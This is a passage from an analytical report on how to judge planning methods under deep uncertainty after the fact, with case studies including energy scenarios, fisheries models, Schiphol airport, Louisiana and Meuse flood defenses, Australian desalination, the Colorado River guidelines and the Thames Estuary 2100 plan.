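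The newest set had an easier test than the others. Its scenarios start in 2005, but the main paper describing them appeared in 2017, after most of the comparison period had passed. Two of the researchers who did the check, Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, had helped develop some of the scenarios. They reported the regional and energy misses openly, but a check by outsiders would carry more weight.

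### British energy scenarios

Having many scenarios doesn't guarantee that they differ in the ways that matter. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009 with what had happened by 2022. Energy demand fell by 21 percent, from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Only one scenario came close to that figure, and in some, demand rose. Many included large-scale carbon capture and storage at coal plants by 2022, but Britain never built it and has since given up coal power. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, more than in most of the scenarios.

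The set of scenarios technically passes on demand, because one scenario was close to the demand that occurred. But a plan that failed only in that scenario would have succeeded in almost 99 percent of the set. A planner could have called it robust, although it failed in the tested future that most resembled the real one.

Gharde and colleagues asked ten energy and climate experts why the scenarios had missed so much. Several pointed to the government departments that commissioned the work, which had their own view of what was realistic. One modeler defended the optimism about carbon capture because oil companies had long used the same equipment to extract more oil. The experts gave these opinions in hindsight and did not agree on a cause.

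Trutnevyte and colleagues found that the choice of scenarios in twelve earlier exercises, from 1978 to 2002, also reflected the debates of the day. The government's 1978 study contained a single forecast, with economic growth of 2 percent a year and rising energy prices, yet its authors said it covered "a wide range of possible futures." By 1994, government-funded modelers were running 18 scenarios, which combined three sets of discount rates with six sets of assumptions about factors such as fuel prices and environmental concern. Trutnevyte and colleagues urge scenario developers to think more about structural changes in the energy system, such as changes in who governs it, and not only about model inputs.

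A wider set of tested futures is more likely to contain the one that occurs but is harder to use. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, modeled British electricity from 1990 to 2014 using actual demand and, where records existed, actual costs. The model calculated the cheapest way to meet demand over the whole period. Across 500 runs with varied assumptions, Britain's actual path cost 13 to 23 percent more than the cheapest one at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, and 9 to 17 percent more at 8 percent.

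Much of the gap came from a rush to build gas-fired power stations in the 1990s. The government wanted new companies to enter the market, and investors didn't know that gas prices would rise after 2000. The model's inputs included that rise, so the gap doesn't measure how well a forecaster in 1990 would have done.

Trutnevyte then generated 500 alternative paths that cost at most 23 percent more than the cheapest. Together they enclosed the real path, but the capacity of each major source, such as coal, gas or nuclear power, varied among them by 10 to 40 gigawatts. A large power station provides roughly one gigawatt. Trutnevyte had also taken the 23 percent limit from the largest gap between the actual and the cheapest costs, which a planner in 1990 could not have known, so the set partly reflected the outcome it was meant to contain. Trutnevyte recommends using such sets to find upper and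 lower bounds, since any one path would match reality only by luck.

### When the better forecast leads to the worse decision

A model that passes the check every year and makes precise predictions can still lead to bad decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows this with simulated fisheries. In one of them, a manager sets a catch limit each year and wants the largest harvest over the long run. The manager has two models of how the fish population grows, neither exactly right. Model 2 predicts next year's stock far better than model 1. Yet a manager who follows model 2 overfishes and ends up with fewer fish and less income, while model 1 leads to almost the same catches as the true model would.

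A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Let x be the size of the stock, K the size at which an unfished stock stops growing, and r its growth rate when the stock is small. A common formula for yearly growth is

g(x) = r · x · (1 − x/K)

If the manager counts future harvests as much as present ones, the best policy is to keep the stock where it grows fastest and catch the growth. The peak is where the slope is zero:

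r · (1 − 2x/K) = 0, which gives x = K/2

The best stock size depends on K but not on r. If the true values are r = 0.5 and K = 100, the manager should keep the stock at 50 and can catch 12.5 a year. A model with r = 1 and K = 100 predicts twice that growth, so its forecasts are badly wrong, but it gives the right stock size. A model with r = 0.7 and K = 60 gives a stock size of 30 and correctly predicts growth of 10.5 at that size. A manager who uses this model catches 10.5 every year, as forecast, and never learns that 12.5 was possible.

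Boettiger's other main simulation involves bass, herring and cormorants, a fish-eating bird. The manager values both the harvest and the birds. The more accurate model led to only 38 percent of the best achievable value, and the less accurate one led to nearly all of it. But bass and cormorant numbers fell well outside the range that the less accurate model predicted. A coverage check would therefore have flagged the model that led to the better decision and passed the other.

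Boettiger chose these cases to show that the trap exists, and he says they can't establish how common it is. But the cases undermine any attempt to rank decisions by the accuracy of the predictions behind them. A forecast-based planner can't claim to have made the better choice just because the forecast came true, nor can an RDM analyst just because the scenario set contained the realized future.

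The trap is most likely when the manager considers too few models. Boettiger suggests using a wider range of them and sometimes trying an action that none of them recommends. In the simplified example, letting the stock grow past 60 would immediately show that the model with accurate forecasts was wrong. He also suggests looking for policies that perform acceptably across many models, but adds that a planner who minimizes regret can still fall into the trap if they chose the models only for their forecasting accuracy.

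### Models that nobody can validate

Many planning models never undergo even these tests. In the RAND paper *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) gives the example of combat models, most of which can never be adequately validated. He argues that analysts can still use such models well, and he identifies and evaluates six legitimate uses. In his view, a model's value depends on what the analyst does with it and on whether the reasoning holds without proof that the model is accurate.

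Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, later proposed adding qualifiers to the word "valid." An analyst might call a model "valid for exploratory analysis," meaning it is suitable for running many combinations of assumptions to see which conclusions still hold. They also want subject experts to be able to understand the model and explain its results in real-world terms.

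A water engineer can judge whether the three conditions RAND identified would really strain the Inland Empire's water supply without trusting the model's cost figures. Comparing the 2005 plan with its replacement relies more on the model, which has to get their relative performance roughly right. Estimating what the 2005 plan would have cost in the weather that actually came relies on it even more, because the model has to be accurate for a plan the agency never carried out.

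## Reconstructing what the rival plan would have done

An evaluator can use a model to estimate what the rival plan would have produced in the future that occurred. Half of this *reconstruction* concerns events that never took place.

Such work is uncommon. *Na het knippen van het lint* ("After Cutting the Ribbon"), a review by KiM, a Dutch government institute for transport research, gives several reasons why officials seldom evaluate infrastructure projects after they open. Policymakers look ahead, project teams break up once the work is finished, and people fear for their reputations.

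### The procedure

Write s* for the realized future and fₘ(x, s*) for the performance of plan x in that future according to model m. The quantity to estimate is

Dₘ = fₘ(chosen plan, s*) − fₘ(rival plan, s*)

A positive value means that the chosen plan did better. An evaluator can estimate it in five steps:

1. Freeze the information. Collect the forecasts, cost estimates and options that planners had on the day of the decision, and set aside everything later.
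2. State the rule by which the other method chooses, and apply it to that information to get the rival plan.
3. Simulate both plans under the conditions that actually occurred.
4. Repeat the simulation with different models.
5. Report the lowest and highest values of Dₘ.

The Inland Empire agency would be a good subject because it had written its forecast-based plan of 2005 before RAND began its analysis. An evaluator could use that plan as the rival instead of inventing one, and simulate how it and the adaptive plan would have performed under the rainfall and import prices that followed.

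Most decisions leave no document setting out the rival plan, so the evaluator has to write it, usually knowing how things turned out. Choosing the rival by a rule such as "the cheapest plan under the agency's published forecast" leaves little room for hindsight. But if the rival only has to be "a sensible adaptive plan", an evaluator who knows that demand soared will think of a trigger for soaring demand. Helgeson found that many robust methods have no rule for picking a single plan, so an evaluator may have to run several robust rivals.

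The opposite mistake is to choose a rival that is bound to lose, such as doing nothing when nobody at the time proposed doing nothing. To guard against both mistakes, someone who favors the rival method and doesn't know the outcome can write the plan from the frozen files.

Simulating an adaptive plan also requires an assumption about whether officials would have obeyed its triggers. Suppose that an adaptive rival would have saved $40 million if officials had acted when the trigger was reached, and would have cost an extra $20 million if they had ignored it. If q is the chance that they act, the average saving in millions of dollars is

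40q − 20(1 − q) = 60q − 20

The rival plan does better only if q is more than one third. An evaluator who assumes perfect obedience (q = 1) reports a saving of 40, but at q = 0.6 the saving is only 16. Officials also revise fixed plans when conditions change, so assuming that a fixed plan stays unchanged for twenty years biases the result in favor of the adaptive one.

The models bring errors of their own. If eₘ(x) is the error that model m makes about plan x, and D is the true difference, then

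Dₘ = D + eₘ(chosen plan) − eₘ(rival plan)

Even a rough model can compare two plans well, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. The evaluator can measure the model's error for the chosen plan by comparing the simulation with what happened, but the error for the rival plan remains unknown. Running a second model helps only if its errors are different. Two models that use the same damage estimates can agree closely and both be wrong, which makes the range in the last step too narrow. If even that range includes zero, the reconstruction doesn't show which plan did better.

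The date of the evaluation matters too. KiM recommends evaluating transport projects about three years after they open, because the full effects haven't appeared after one year and other changes obscure them after five. Decades may pass before a flood defense faces the event that planners built it for.

### Schiphol airport, 1995 to 2007

In 2007, Kwakkel and colleagues compared the 1995 master plan for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, with an adaptive version of their own. To write an airport master plan, planners forecast demand, work out which facilities it requires, and develop one way of providing them in detail. According to *Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010), the Schiphol planners started from a forecast of passenger numbers in 2015 and converted it into a number of flights using the average number of passengers per plane. They meant the plan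 to last 20 years, but air traffic grew so much faster than they expected that the plan was obsolete by 1999.

The 2007 comparison suggested that an adaptive version of the plan could have produced better results from 1995 to 2007. Kwakkel and colleagues later described this comparison as theoretical and carried out a quantitative one, which simulated thirty years of possible futures.

The comparison rightly sets an adaptive plan against a forecast-based one for the same airport over the same years. But by 2007 anyone writing an adaptive plan for 1995 knew that demand had outrun the forecast, and could prepare for that surprise alone. A planner in 1995 would also have had to prepare for weak demand, stricter noise rules or the loss of a major airline, and each of those preparations would have taken money or attention.

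Schiphol's forecast was also already known to have failed. Kwakkel and colleagues list it with other airports they consider planning failures. Denver built a new airport for growth that didn't come and ended up with fewer flights than the old one had handled. Montréal's Mirabel airport, whose planners expected 40 million passengers by 2025, closed to passengers in 2004. An adaptive plan will usually look good at such airports. Its drawbacks would show up at an airport where the forecast came true, for example in land that planners kept free for a runway and never used.

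Boston's airport, also on the list, planned a runway in the early 1970s but could not open it until 2006 because regulations changed and local opposition was strong. An adaptive plan with a trigger for building that runway would have faced the same opposition, which is why triggers need scrutiny.

It is also unclear how rigid the real plan was. Kwakkel and colleagues accepted, when discussing their later simulations, that planners would probably change a master plan once events departed from the forecast. They left such changes out because they did not know how to model the long renegotiations among the parties that produce them. A fair reconstruction for 1995 to 2007 would compare the adaptive plan with everything officials did after 1999, including their improvised fixes to the plan.

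For these reasons the Schiphol result is weak evidence. It shows that someone can write an adaptive plan that fits the years after 1995, but not that planners in 1995 would have written it. The evidence would be stronger if planners wrote adaptive plans from the 1995 files of several airports without knowing what happened next. Even then, the exercise would test adaptive plans and not robust methods as such, since forecast-based planners can write adaptive plans too, as they did for the Thames.

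### Floods with and without the works

In a flood replay, engineers calculate the flooding from a past storm with and without the defenses. *A Coastwide Risk Reduction Hindcast* (2025) does this for Louisiana. The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority, the state agency responsible for flood protection and coastal restoration, commissioned the work from The Water Institute and Purdue University.

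The researchers modeled a "No Investment" coast, with the levees, floodwalls and pumps as they were before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. They then let the sea rise and the land sink until about 2020, with no repairs or improvements. They compared this coast with one that had all the projects completed by 2020 by simulating Katrina, three later hurricanes (Isaac, Laura and Ida) and 645 artificial storms on both.

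Hurricane Isaac struck in 2012, when the new defenses around New Orleans were mostly complete. Flood damage inside the defenses was minimal, both in reality and in the simulation. The researchers estimated that without the defenses, the damage would have been tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They put the benefit at up to $165 billion, compared with a construction cost of $18.2 billion, and concluded that the system had paid for itself in that one storm.

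The simulated damage matches the actual damage, which supports the half of the calculation that anyone can check. The other half depends on how often the old levees would have broken. The highest estimate is about as large as the $166 billion of damage that Katrina caused. The researchers allowed levees to break only in the "No Investment" case. For the improved system, they assumed that water came only over the top of the levees or from rain, as it did in Isaac. The simulated storm also hits a coast that has gone about fifteen years without repairs, whereas Isaac arrived seven years after Katrina.

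"No Investment" is also a very weak rival. Katrina killed more than 1,300 people, and no government would plausibly have left New Orleans unrepaired for fifteen years. Realistic rivals would include restoring the old level of protection or building to a higher level than the engineers chose.

The artificial storms partly solve the problem of relying on a single outcome, the hurricanes that happened to arrive. Across all the artificial storms, the New Orleans system prevents an average of $6.1 billion to $7.8 billion of damage a year, and its benefits are 4 to 10 times its cost. These estimates still depend on how likely the researchers took each kind of storm to be, and parties facing deep uncertainty may disagree about that.

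Hurricane Ida tested the finished system in August 2021. Flood Protection Authority-East, which operates part of the system, reports in *Hurricane Ida* that it worked as designed and kept floodwater out of three parishes. Scientific American's *Rebuilt New Orleans Levees Saved Lives and Property* (2022) reports that the reinsurer Munich Re put Ida's total damage at $65 billion and said the levees had prevented much higher losses. But Infrastructure Report Card's *Hurricane Ida Wreaks Havoc, but Louisiana's Levees Hold Firm* cautions that the surge, though significant, was less of a threat than it might have been. A somewhat lower and cheaper system might therefore have held too.

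Comparing a new flood with an old one is easier than a replay, but it can mislead badly. In July 2021, the Meuse carried 3,310 cubic meters of water a second past St. Pieter, near where it enters the Netherlands from Belgium. This was the highest flow ever measured there. Yet the water at Lith, far downstream, peaked 53 centimeters lower than in 1993, when the flow at St. Pieter was 3,039 cubic meters a second. The Dutch had widened the river and lowered its floodplains between the two floods, but the comparison alone doesn't show that these works caused the whole difference.

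Strijker, Asselman and colleagues (2023) found in *The 2021 flood event in the Dutch Meuse and tributaries* that the river works helped. But the 2021 flood was also unusually short, and a short flood wave flattens as it travels downstream. Its shape alone left downstream water levels up to a meter lower than a wave of average shape would have. To separate the effect of the works from the effect of the flood's shape, an evaluator would have to run the 2021 flood through models of the river before and after the works.

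Even that replay would contain an error that doesn't cancel out when the two rivers are compared. According to VU Amsterdam, the water rose up to half a meter higher than predicted in some places, partly because the riverbed changed during the flood. Strijker and colleagues counted at least 22 holes in the bed, 3 to 15 meters deep, along a six-kilometer stretch that the Dutch had hardly widened. The water there ran faster than it had before the works. A model with a fixed riverbed would therefore make a larger error for the river with the works than for the river without them.

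In 2007, Meijer and Vieira da Silva simulated a flood of 3,275 cubic meters a second on the Meuse before and after the widening. Afterward, the simulated water flowed faster at three places where no widening was planned. One was Berg, where a deep hole opened near the ferry crossing in 2021. According to Wageningen University & Research's *Summer floods July 2021 exposed Meuse's vulnerability*, many of the projects are still incomplete, so the 2021 flood tested a partly finished plan.

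Neither river case compares a robust method with a forecast-based one. Planners using either approach would have built something after Katrina or the Meuse floods of the 1990s. To compare the approaches, an evaluator would need to know how high a levee or how wide a channel planners would have chosen under each, and simulate the same flood with both designs.

### Early desalination plants in Australia

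Protection looked like a bargain after these floods, whereas Australia's desalination plants looked expensive. During a long drought, state governments ordered the plants, which can turn seawater into drinking water whether or not it rains. Six of them, with completion dates from 2006 to 2012, cost 10.2 billion Australian dollars. The Melbourne plant cost $3.5 billion and could supply 43 percent of the city's yearly consumption. Heavy rain and floods came to eastern Australia before it was finished.

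*Australia's Urban Water Sector* (2011), a report by the Productivity Commission, the national government's independent advisory body, estimated the extra cost of the rush to build desalination plants in Melbourne and Perth. It compared the plants with cheaper sources of water, and with building smaller plants or building later. The estimated extra cost was $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion over 10 years, or $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion over 20 years, at present value. Cheaper sources in various parts of the country included groundwater and water bought from farmers.

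The Productivity Commission's estimate compares sets of projects. A plant that works in any weather is robust in the everyday sense, but the governments may not have used a robust method to choose it. The Commission describes highly politicized decisions made from short lists of options. Its estimate is therefore evidence against buying so much insurance so early, but little evidence for or against robust methods.

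Some cheaper options also depended on political choices that governments had refused to make. Victoria, the state that includes Melbourne, had built a new pipeline but would use it only in an emergency. The Productivity Commission estimated that this policy would add about $312 million to costs over 20 years (range $229 million to $736 million). Governments also ruled out adding treated wastewater to drinking supplies because communities opposed it. If an evaluator's rival plan includes such options, part of its advantage comes from assuming that governments would have allowed them.

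Waiting also has costs. The Productivity Commission estimated that stage 3a water restrictions in Melbourne would cost the community between $420 million and $1.5 billion over 10 years. Once the dams are full, it is easy to forget that a city that delayed its plant would have risked more of these restrictions if the drought had lasted longer.

A second estimate comes closer to comparing planning methods. In *real options* planning, a city spends a little early to keep several projects ready and commits to one only as rainfall becomes known. The Productivity Commission calculated that this would make water supply in Melbourne and Perth about $1.1 billion cheaper over 10 years than traditional planning. But real options planners assign probabilities to rainfall scenarios, so the estimate compares fixed planning with adaptive planning that still relies partly on forecasts.

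The saving also depends on officials being willing to wait. A 2006 review estimated that Sydney could expect to save $1.1 billion by committing to a desalination plant when its dams were 30 percent full instead of 48 percent. The government committed at 34 percent, which the Productivity Commission considered consistent with the official trigger. By the time the government signed the contract, the dams had risen to 57 percent. A modeler who assumed that officials would pause once the dams rose again would have overestimated the saving.

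Sydney Water objected to the draft report in *Australia's urban water sector* (2011), calling the plant an essential component of the city's water supply and saying that the draft contained inaccurate comments about the decision to build it. The objection concerns Sydney, so it doesn't directly challenge the figures for Melbourne and Perth. Melbourne Water's response, also titled *Australia's urban water sector*, supports the inquiry in general terms.

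*Submission to Productivity Commission Inquiry into Australia's Urban Water Sector* questions the idea that water had become permanently scarce. But it also reports that a Professor Langford had argued that Melbourne could not rely on dams as rainfall declined, and had favored a desalination plant when its expected price was $3.1 billion. An evaluator using only the information available at that time would have to include his advice along with more hopeful views. A planner who accepted his advice had good reason to build early, even though the rain later returned.

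The estimate is also only partly a reconstruction. The Productivity Commission finished its report in August 2011, when the Melbourne plant was still incomplete and most of the 20 years lay ahead, so its modelers had to assume future rainfall. The range of $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion reflects different modeling assumptions, and an error common to all the runs wouldn't widen it. The Commission published the computer files for both cities with a user's guide, so other researchers can now replace the assumed rainfall with the rainfall recorded since 2011 and see how much of the extra cost remains.

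## What reviews of long-running plans have found

Officials have reviewed a few large water plans that include triggers, regular updates or tests across many futures. Their reviews tend to mix three findings: that the agency carried out the plan, that it adjusted the plan in time, and that the plan did better than an alternative would have. Only the last bears directly on whether the planners chose well, because an agency can faithfully carry out a poor plan or promptly adjust one that costs more than it needs to.

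| Plan | Did the agency carry it out? | Did it adjust in time? | Has a review compared it with a rival plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado River guidelines, 2007 | Yes, every year | Partly: extra cuts came in 2019, but the reservoirs later fell to record lows | No |
| Thames Estuary 2100, 2012 | Under way | It moved a deadline forward, but the work is still to come | No |
| Dutch Delta Programme, 2014 | Under way | Too early to know | No |
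| Louisiana coastal master plans, from 2007 | Partly: the state canceled a flagship project | The state issues a new plan every five or six years | Only with building nothing |

### The Colorado River guidelines of 2007

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. Most of its stored water is in two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, which is farther downstream. The federal Bureau of Reclamation operates their dams. The states divided the river among themselves in a 1922 compact. *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Wallace, Wainger and colleagues, 2024) calls the compact a classic example of two biases: expecting present conditions to continue and underestimating the chance of bad outcomes.

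Flows into the Colorado River's reservoirs from 2000 to 2005 were the lowest on record for any five-year period. *Milestone Colorado River management plan mostly worked amid epic drought, review finds* (Pitzer, 2020) reports that the water stored in Lake Powell and Lake Mead fell from 55.7 million acre-feet to 29.7 million. (A million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometers.) Officials had been deciding each year how to respond to drought, but in December 2007 the government adopted guidelines to last until 2026. They tie the yearly release from Lake Powell, and any cuts in deliveries from Lake Mead, to the water levels in the lakes. They also let downstream users leave water in Lake Mead and take it later.

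These triggers make the guidelines partly adaptive, but planners did not choose them with a robust decision method. The bureau relied on probabilistic projections at the time and did not start using Robust Decision Making (RDM) until 2012. If the guidelines turned out badly, that might count against forecast-based planning, but not against RDM.

The bureau's 2007 environmental study compared several rival sets of rules, including one that would have kept more water in the reservoirs through larger cuts in deliveries.

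### "Largely effective" in 2020

The 2007 interim guidelines for Colorado River shortages in the Lower Basin required the Bureau of Reclamation to start a formal review by the end of 2020. The bureau's *Review of the Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2021) concluded that the guidelines were "largely effective", judged against both the purpose officials had stated in 2007, which included making deliveries more predictable, and the themes of the same decision, such as encouraging conservation and negotiating before going to court.

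When the Bureau of Reclamation presented the draft of its *Review of the Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2020), it explained that the review did not analyze how planners had developed the guidelines, which is the question that matters most for judging a planning method. It also said that the review "does not imply correctness of any particular operational provision." Tribes, states, environmental groups and others had sent 17 letters about the review's scope. Their most significant comments concerned how the guidelines came about, including the modeling, and the bureau considered some of these comments outside that scope.

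It did include a detailed record of each year's operations, which listed the bureau's short-term projections beside the results. In January 2017, for example, the bureau projected that Lake Powell would stand at 3,607.7 feet above sea level at the end of September. The lake reached 3,628.3 feet, about 21 feet higher. The April projection was almost 13 feet too high and the August one about 2 feet too high. Such errors matter because the guidelines use projected lake levels to set releases. But a comparison like this tests the forecasts and doesn't show whether other rules would have worked better with the same forecasts.

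The reviewers credited the storage scheme with nearly 3.2 million acre-feet of water saved in Lake Mead. They also found that severe drought had undermined the aims of keeping shortages small downstream and sparing the upstream states the risk of forced cuts. In 2019, twelve years after the guidelines, the states had to add drought contingency plans with further reductions. The review did not analyze those plans in detail, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the guidelines themselves.

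Colorado River officials disagreed about what the lake levels showed. Pitzer quotes Chris Harris, then head of California's Colorado River board, who considered it a sign of success that the lakes had stayed about half full since 2007. Amy Haas, who led the upstream states' commission, objected that the rules had required Lake Powell to release 9 million acre-feet a year from 2015 to 2019 despite poor inflows. Lake Mead had still not risen much, which she attributed largely to downstream users taking too much water.

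Neither review compared the guidelines with another plan. Until 2020 the downstream states had also avoided an official shortage, which many counted as a success. But earlier cuts would probably have left more water in storage for the following years. Whether that would have been better depends on how dry those years were and how much the cuts would have cost farms and cities.

### "Not robust enough" in 2026

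The following years were dry. The government declared the first official shortage on the lower river in August 2021. In August 2026 Lake Mead fell to its lowest recorded level, and Lake Powell did the same about a week later (Gardner 2026, *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*). According to the Interior Department (2026), the two lakes together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

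The river's natural flow, meaning the flow without human use or storage, averaged 14.8 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2017. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), it averaged 12.1 million from 2016 to 2025, 18 percent less. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million.

In the same document, the environmental study for the next set of rules, the bureau describes the 2007 guidelines as "not robust enough" to protect the people and resources that depend on the river. In 2020 it had called them largely effective. The lakes fell between the two assessments, but the bureau also changed its standard, from whether the guidelines served their stated purpose to whether, as it asked in 2026, they had reduced risk sufficiently. A plan can meet the first standard by improving predictability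 and encouraging conservation, and still fail the second because the reservoirs keep falling.

To explain the shortfall, the bureau also argues that probabilistic projections in earlier planning "did not convey the actual risks facing the system" and contributed to weak protection against the drought. This explanation deserves some weight because the bureau is criticizing its own forecast-based analysis.

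But the bureau did not test this explanation, and it made the argument in a document defending its use of newer methods. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with what Carly Jerla, who co-wrote the 2020 review, told Pitzer: the reservoir levels, the releases from Lake Powell and the success of the storage scheme had all been within the range of the bureau's projections. If so, the projections did include a future close to what happened, at least up to 2020. The mistake may have been in the probabilities, or planners may have understood the risk and accepted it.

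Politics is another possible explanation. Larger cuts in 2007 would have required seven states to agree on who should lose water. By 2026 the same states had a far more thorough analysis of the risks and had still not reached a long-term agreement. A robust analysis in 2007 might therefore have revealed the risks without changing the plan.

### What the 2012 study warned about

The bureau first used RDM on the river in its 2012 Basin Study. According to a RAND summary reproduced in Coyote Gulch's *Adapting to a Changing #ColoradoRiver* (2013), RAND joined the study team in January 2012, looked for conditions in which the basin could not meet its delivery goals, and tested packages of measures across thousands of futures.

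The analysts found that Lake Mead was likely to drop below 1,000 feet in futures where the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The real river soon met both conditions. The ten-year dry spell from 2012 to 2021 was longer and drier than the eight-year drought the analysts had described.

The analysts identified the danger before most of the dry years had happened, which counts in the method's favor, but the warning did not require much foresight. The average over the previous century was already close to 15 million acre-feet, and the drought of 2000 to 2005 was recent. A forecaster who gave more weight to recent years could have given the same warning. To show that RDM added something, an evaluator would have to find the forecasts that agencies were using in 2012 and check whether they predicted a milder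 future.

The study also didn't lead to a decision that anyone can evaluate. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination among the options that consistently helped, and describes the study as a foundation for later discussions. The 2007 guidelines stayed in force. Water users did save more in later years, but they could also see the lakes falling, so their savings are weak evidence that the study changed anything.

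### The rules that replace them

The new rules are the first on the river for which the bureau used methods for deep uncertainty to compare options across many resources, from water deliveries to fish. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains the procedure. Analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs to produce 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060. Experts set a performance goal for each resource, such as never letting Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet, ten feet above the level at which its dam can no longer generate power. The robustness score is again the share of futures in which an option meets the goal.

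The analysts then searched for the flow conditions that best separate success from failure, as RAND had done for the Inland Empire. One option, Supply Driven, would set releases from Lake Powell mainly by the river's flow over the previous three years. The bureau found that this option was likely to miss the 3,500-foot goal if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten-year period. Since the driest decade on record averaged 11.8 million, the bureau expects the option to fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

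This result is less certain than it may seem. The analysts set each threshold so that about 90 percent of the futures on the safe side of it meet the goal, but this does not mean that 90 percent of the futures on the other side miss it. A flow of 11.8 million acre-feet is also so close to the threshold that a small error in the model could change the result.

On August 21, 2026, the government adopted a different option. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the process began in 2023 and ended without the states agreeing on long-term rules. The bureau had intended to adopt guidelines lasting about 20 years, but it now has a ten-year framework under which it will normally write new operating rules every two years. These rules can cut downstream deliveries by up to 3 million acre-feet a year and set annual releases from Lake Powell between 5 million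 and 12 million acre-feet.

Such a loose framework will be difficult to judge because very different decisions would all count as following it, whereas events can show that a fixed plan was wrong. The framework's robustness scores assume one version of the rules, which the bureau may not follow. A reviewer in 2036 will have to separate the effects of the framework from those of the five or so sets of rules that officials write under it.

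The alternatives, however, are unusually well documented. The bureau simulated five other options under the same futures. One approximates the practice before 2007, with a usual release from Lake Powell of 8.23 million acre-feet a year and downstream cuts of no more than 0.6 million. A reviewer could simulate all five with the flows that arrive after 2026.

An evaluator could start without waiting ten years by using the recorded flows from 2008 to 2025 to run the bureau's model under the 2007 guidelines, the older practice and the options that planners rejected in 2007. This would show how much water each set of rules would have left in the lakes and how large the cuts would have been. The bureau ran its new comparison only for future years.

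### The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan of 2012, which covers London's tidal flood defenses beyond the end of the century, is often cited as a model of adaptive planning. As described earlier, though, British planners chose it based mainly on a forecast, so its record is evidence about adaptive plans more than about robust decision methods.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan belongs to the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood protection in England. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a fixed schedule in which staff check a set of indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The agency has kept to this schedule, with the first check in 2016 and the full review in 2021. In August 2026 it added a summary of the 15-year review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), a collection of documents it keeps up to date.

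The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) states that its reviews aim to find out whether the estuary is changing differently from what planners expected, and whether the planned works need to be reconsidered. The reviews resemble the yearly check on southern bluefin tuna, but they are less frequent and leave more room for judgment.

Researchers examined ten indicators for the 2021 review, including sea level, river flows and the people and property in the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). Hatchwell (2021), in *key findings from the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 monitoring review*, reports that sea level had risen by an average of 3.6 millimeters a year since 1990, compared with an earlier trend of 1.4. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* adds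 that most defenses were still in good condition but were deteriorating faster because of climate change.

As a result, the agency's 2023 update moved the deadline for raising defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect central London, from 2065 to 2050. Marine Industry News' *Thames Estuary flood defence work pulled forward because of climate change* describes how the agency, councils and the port authority will work together to raise the defenses sooner.

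This adjustment depended heavily on forecasts. At 3.6 millimeters a year, the sea would rise only about 28 centimeters between 2021 and 2100, so the reviewers' figure of up to 1.15 meters by 2100 assumes that the rise will speed up greatly. They had to use a projection, because planners who waited until the water reached a dangerous level would have no time left to build. But a forecast-based planner with the same projection would also have moved the date forward.

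Bringing work forward has a price as well. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, £100 million of work in 2065 costs the equivalent of

£100 million / 1.035¹⁵ ≈ £60 million

in 2050. Building 15 years earlier therefore costs an extra £40 million in 2050 terms for every £100 million of work. The change pays only if the higher walls prevent more than that in damage, or bring other benefits of the same value, between 2050 and 2065. Nobody will know for decades whether they do.

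Some revisions were unrelated to changes in the estuary. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that staff corrected the projected loss of tidal habitat by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598. Regular reviews help catch such errors, but an evaluator should count this as a correction to the plan's own figures rather than a response to new conditions.

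Carrying out the revised plan is not assured either, because meeting any new deadline depends on setting aside land and paying for defenses. In the *TE2100 Advisory Group letter to the Secretary of State*, the plan's outside advisers, the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan Advisory Group, ask the government to give the plan legal force in land-use planning, find a long-term source of money, and review how to maintain and fund defenses that belong to third parties.

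No Thames review compares the plan with an alternative. The agency reports that the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, but these figures describe what the whole system of defenses protects. Any plan that kept the existing barrier and walls in working order could be credited with nearly the same benefits. A useful comparison would be with a plan that scheduled the same works for 2065 without reviewing them later, or with one that built higher walls at the start.

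### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands runs a similar cycle on a national scale. In 2014 the government adopted a set of decisions on flood protection and fresh water, along with a strategy for each region. Its approach, which it calls adaptive delta management, has much in common with Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which maps out sequences of actions. Forecasts have a large role here too. The legal safety standards for dikes, in force since 2017, are based partly on flood probabilities and cost-benefit analysis.

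Officials recalibrate the program every six years. At the first recalibration, in 2020, they kept the main decisions and strategies and made smaller adjustments. By then, research on the Antarctic ice sheet had raised the possibility that sea level would rise much faster after 2050. The government responded with a research program on sea-level rise and left the main works as they were. In 2023 the national weather institute, KNMI, estimated that the sea could rise by up to about 1.2 meters on the Dutch coast by 2100 if emissions stay high, and said it could not rule out 2.5 meters.

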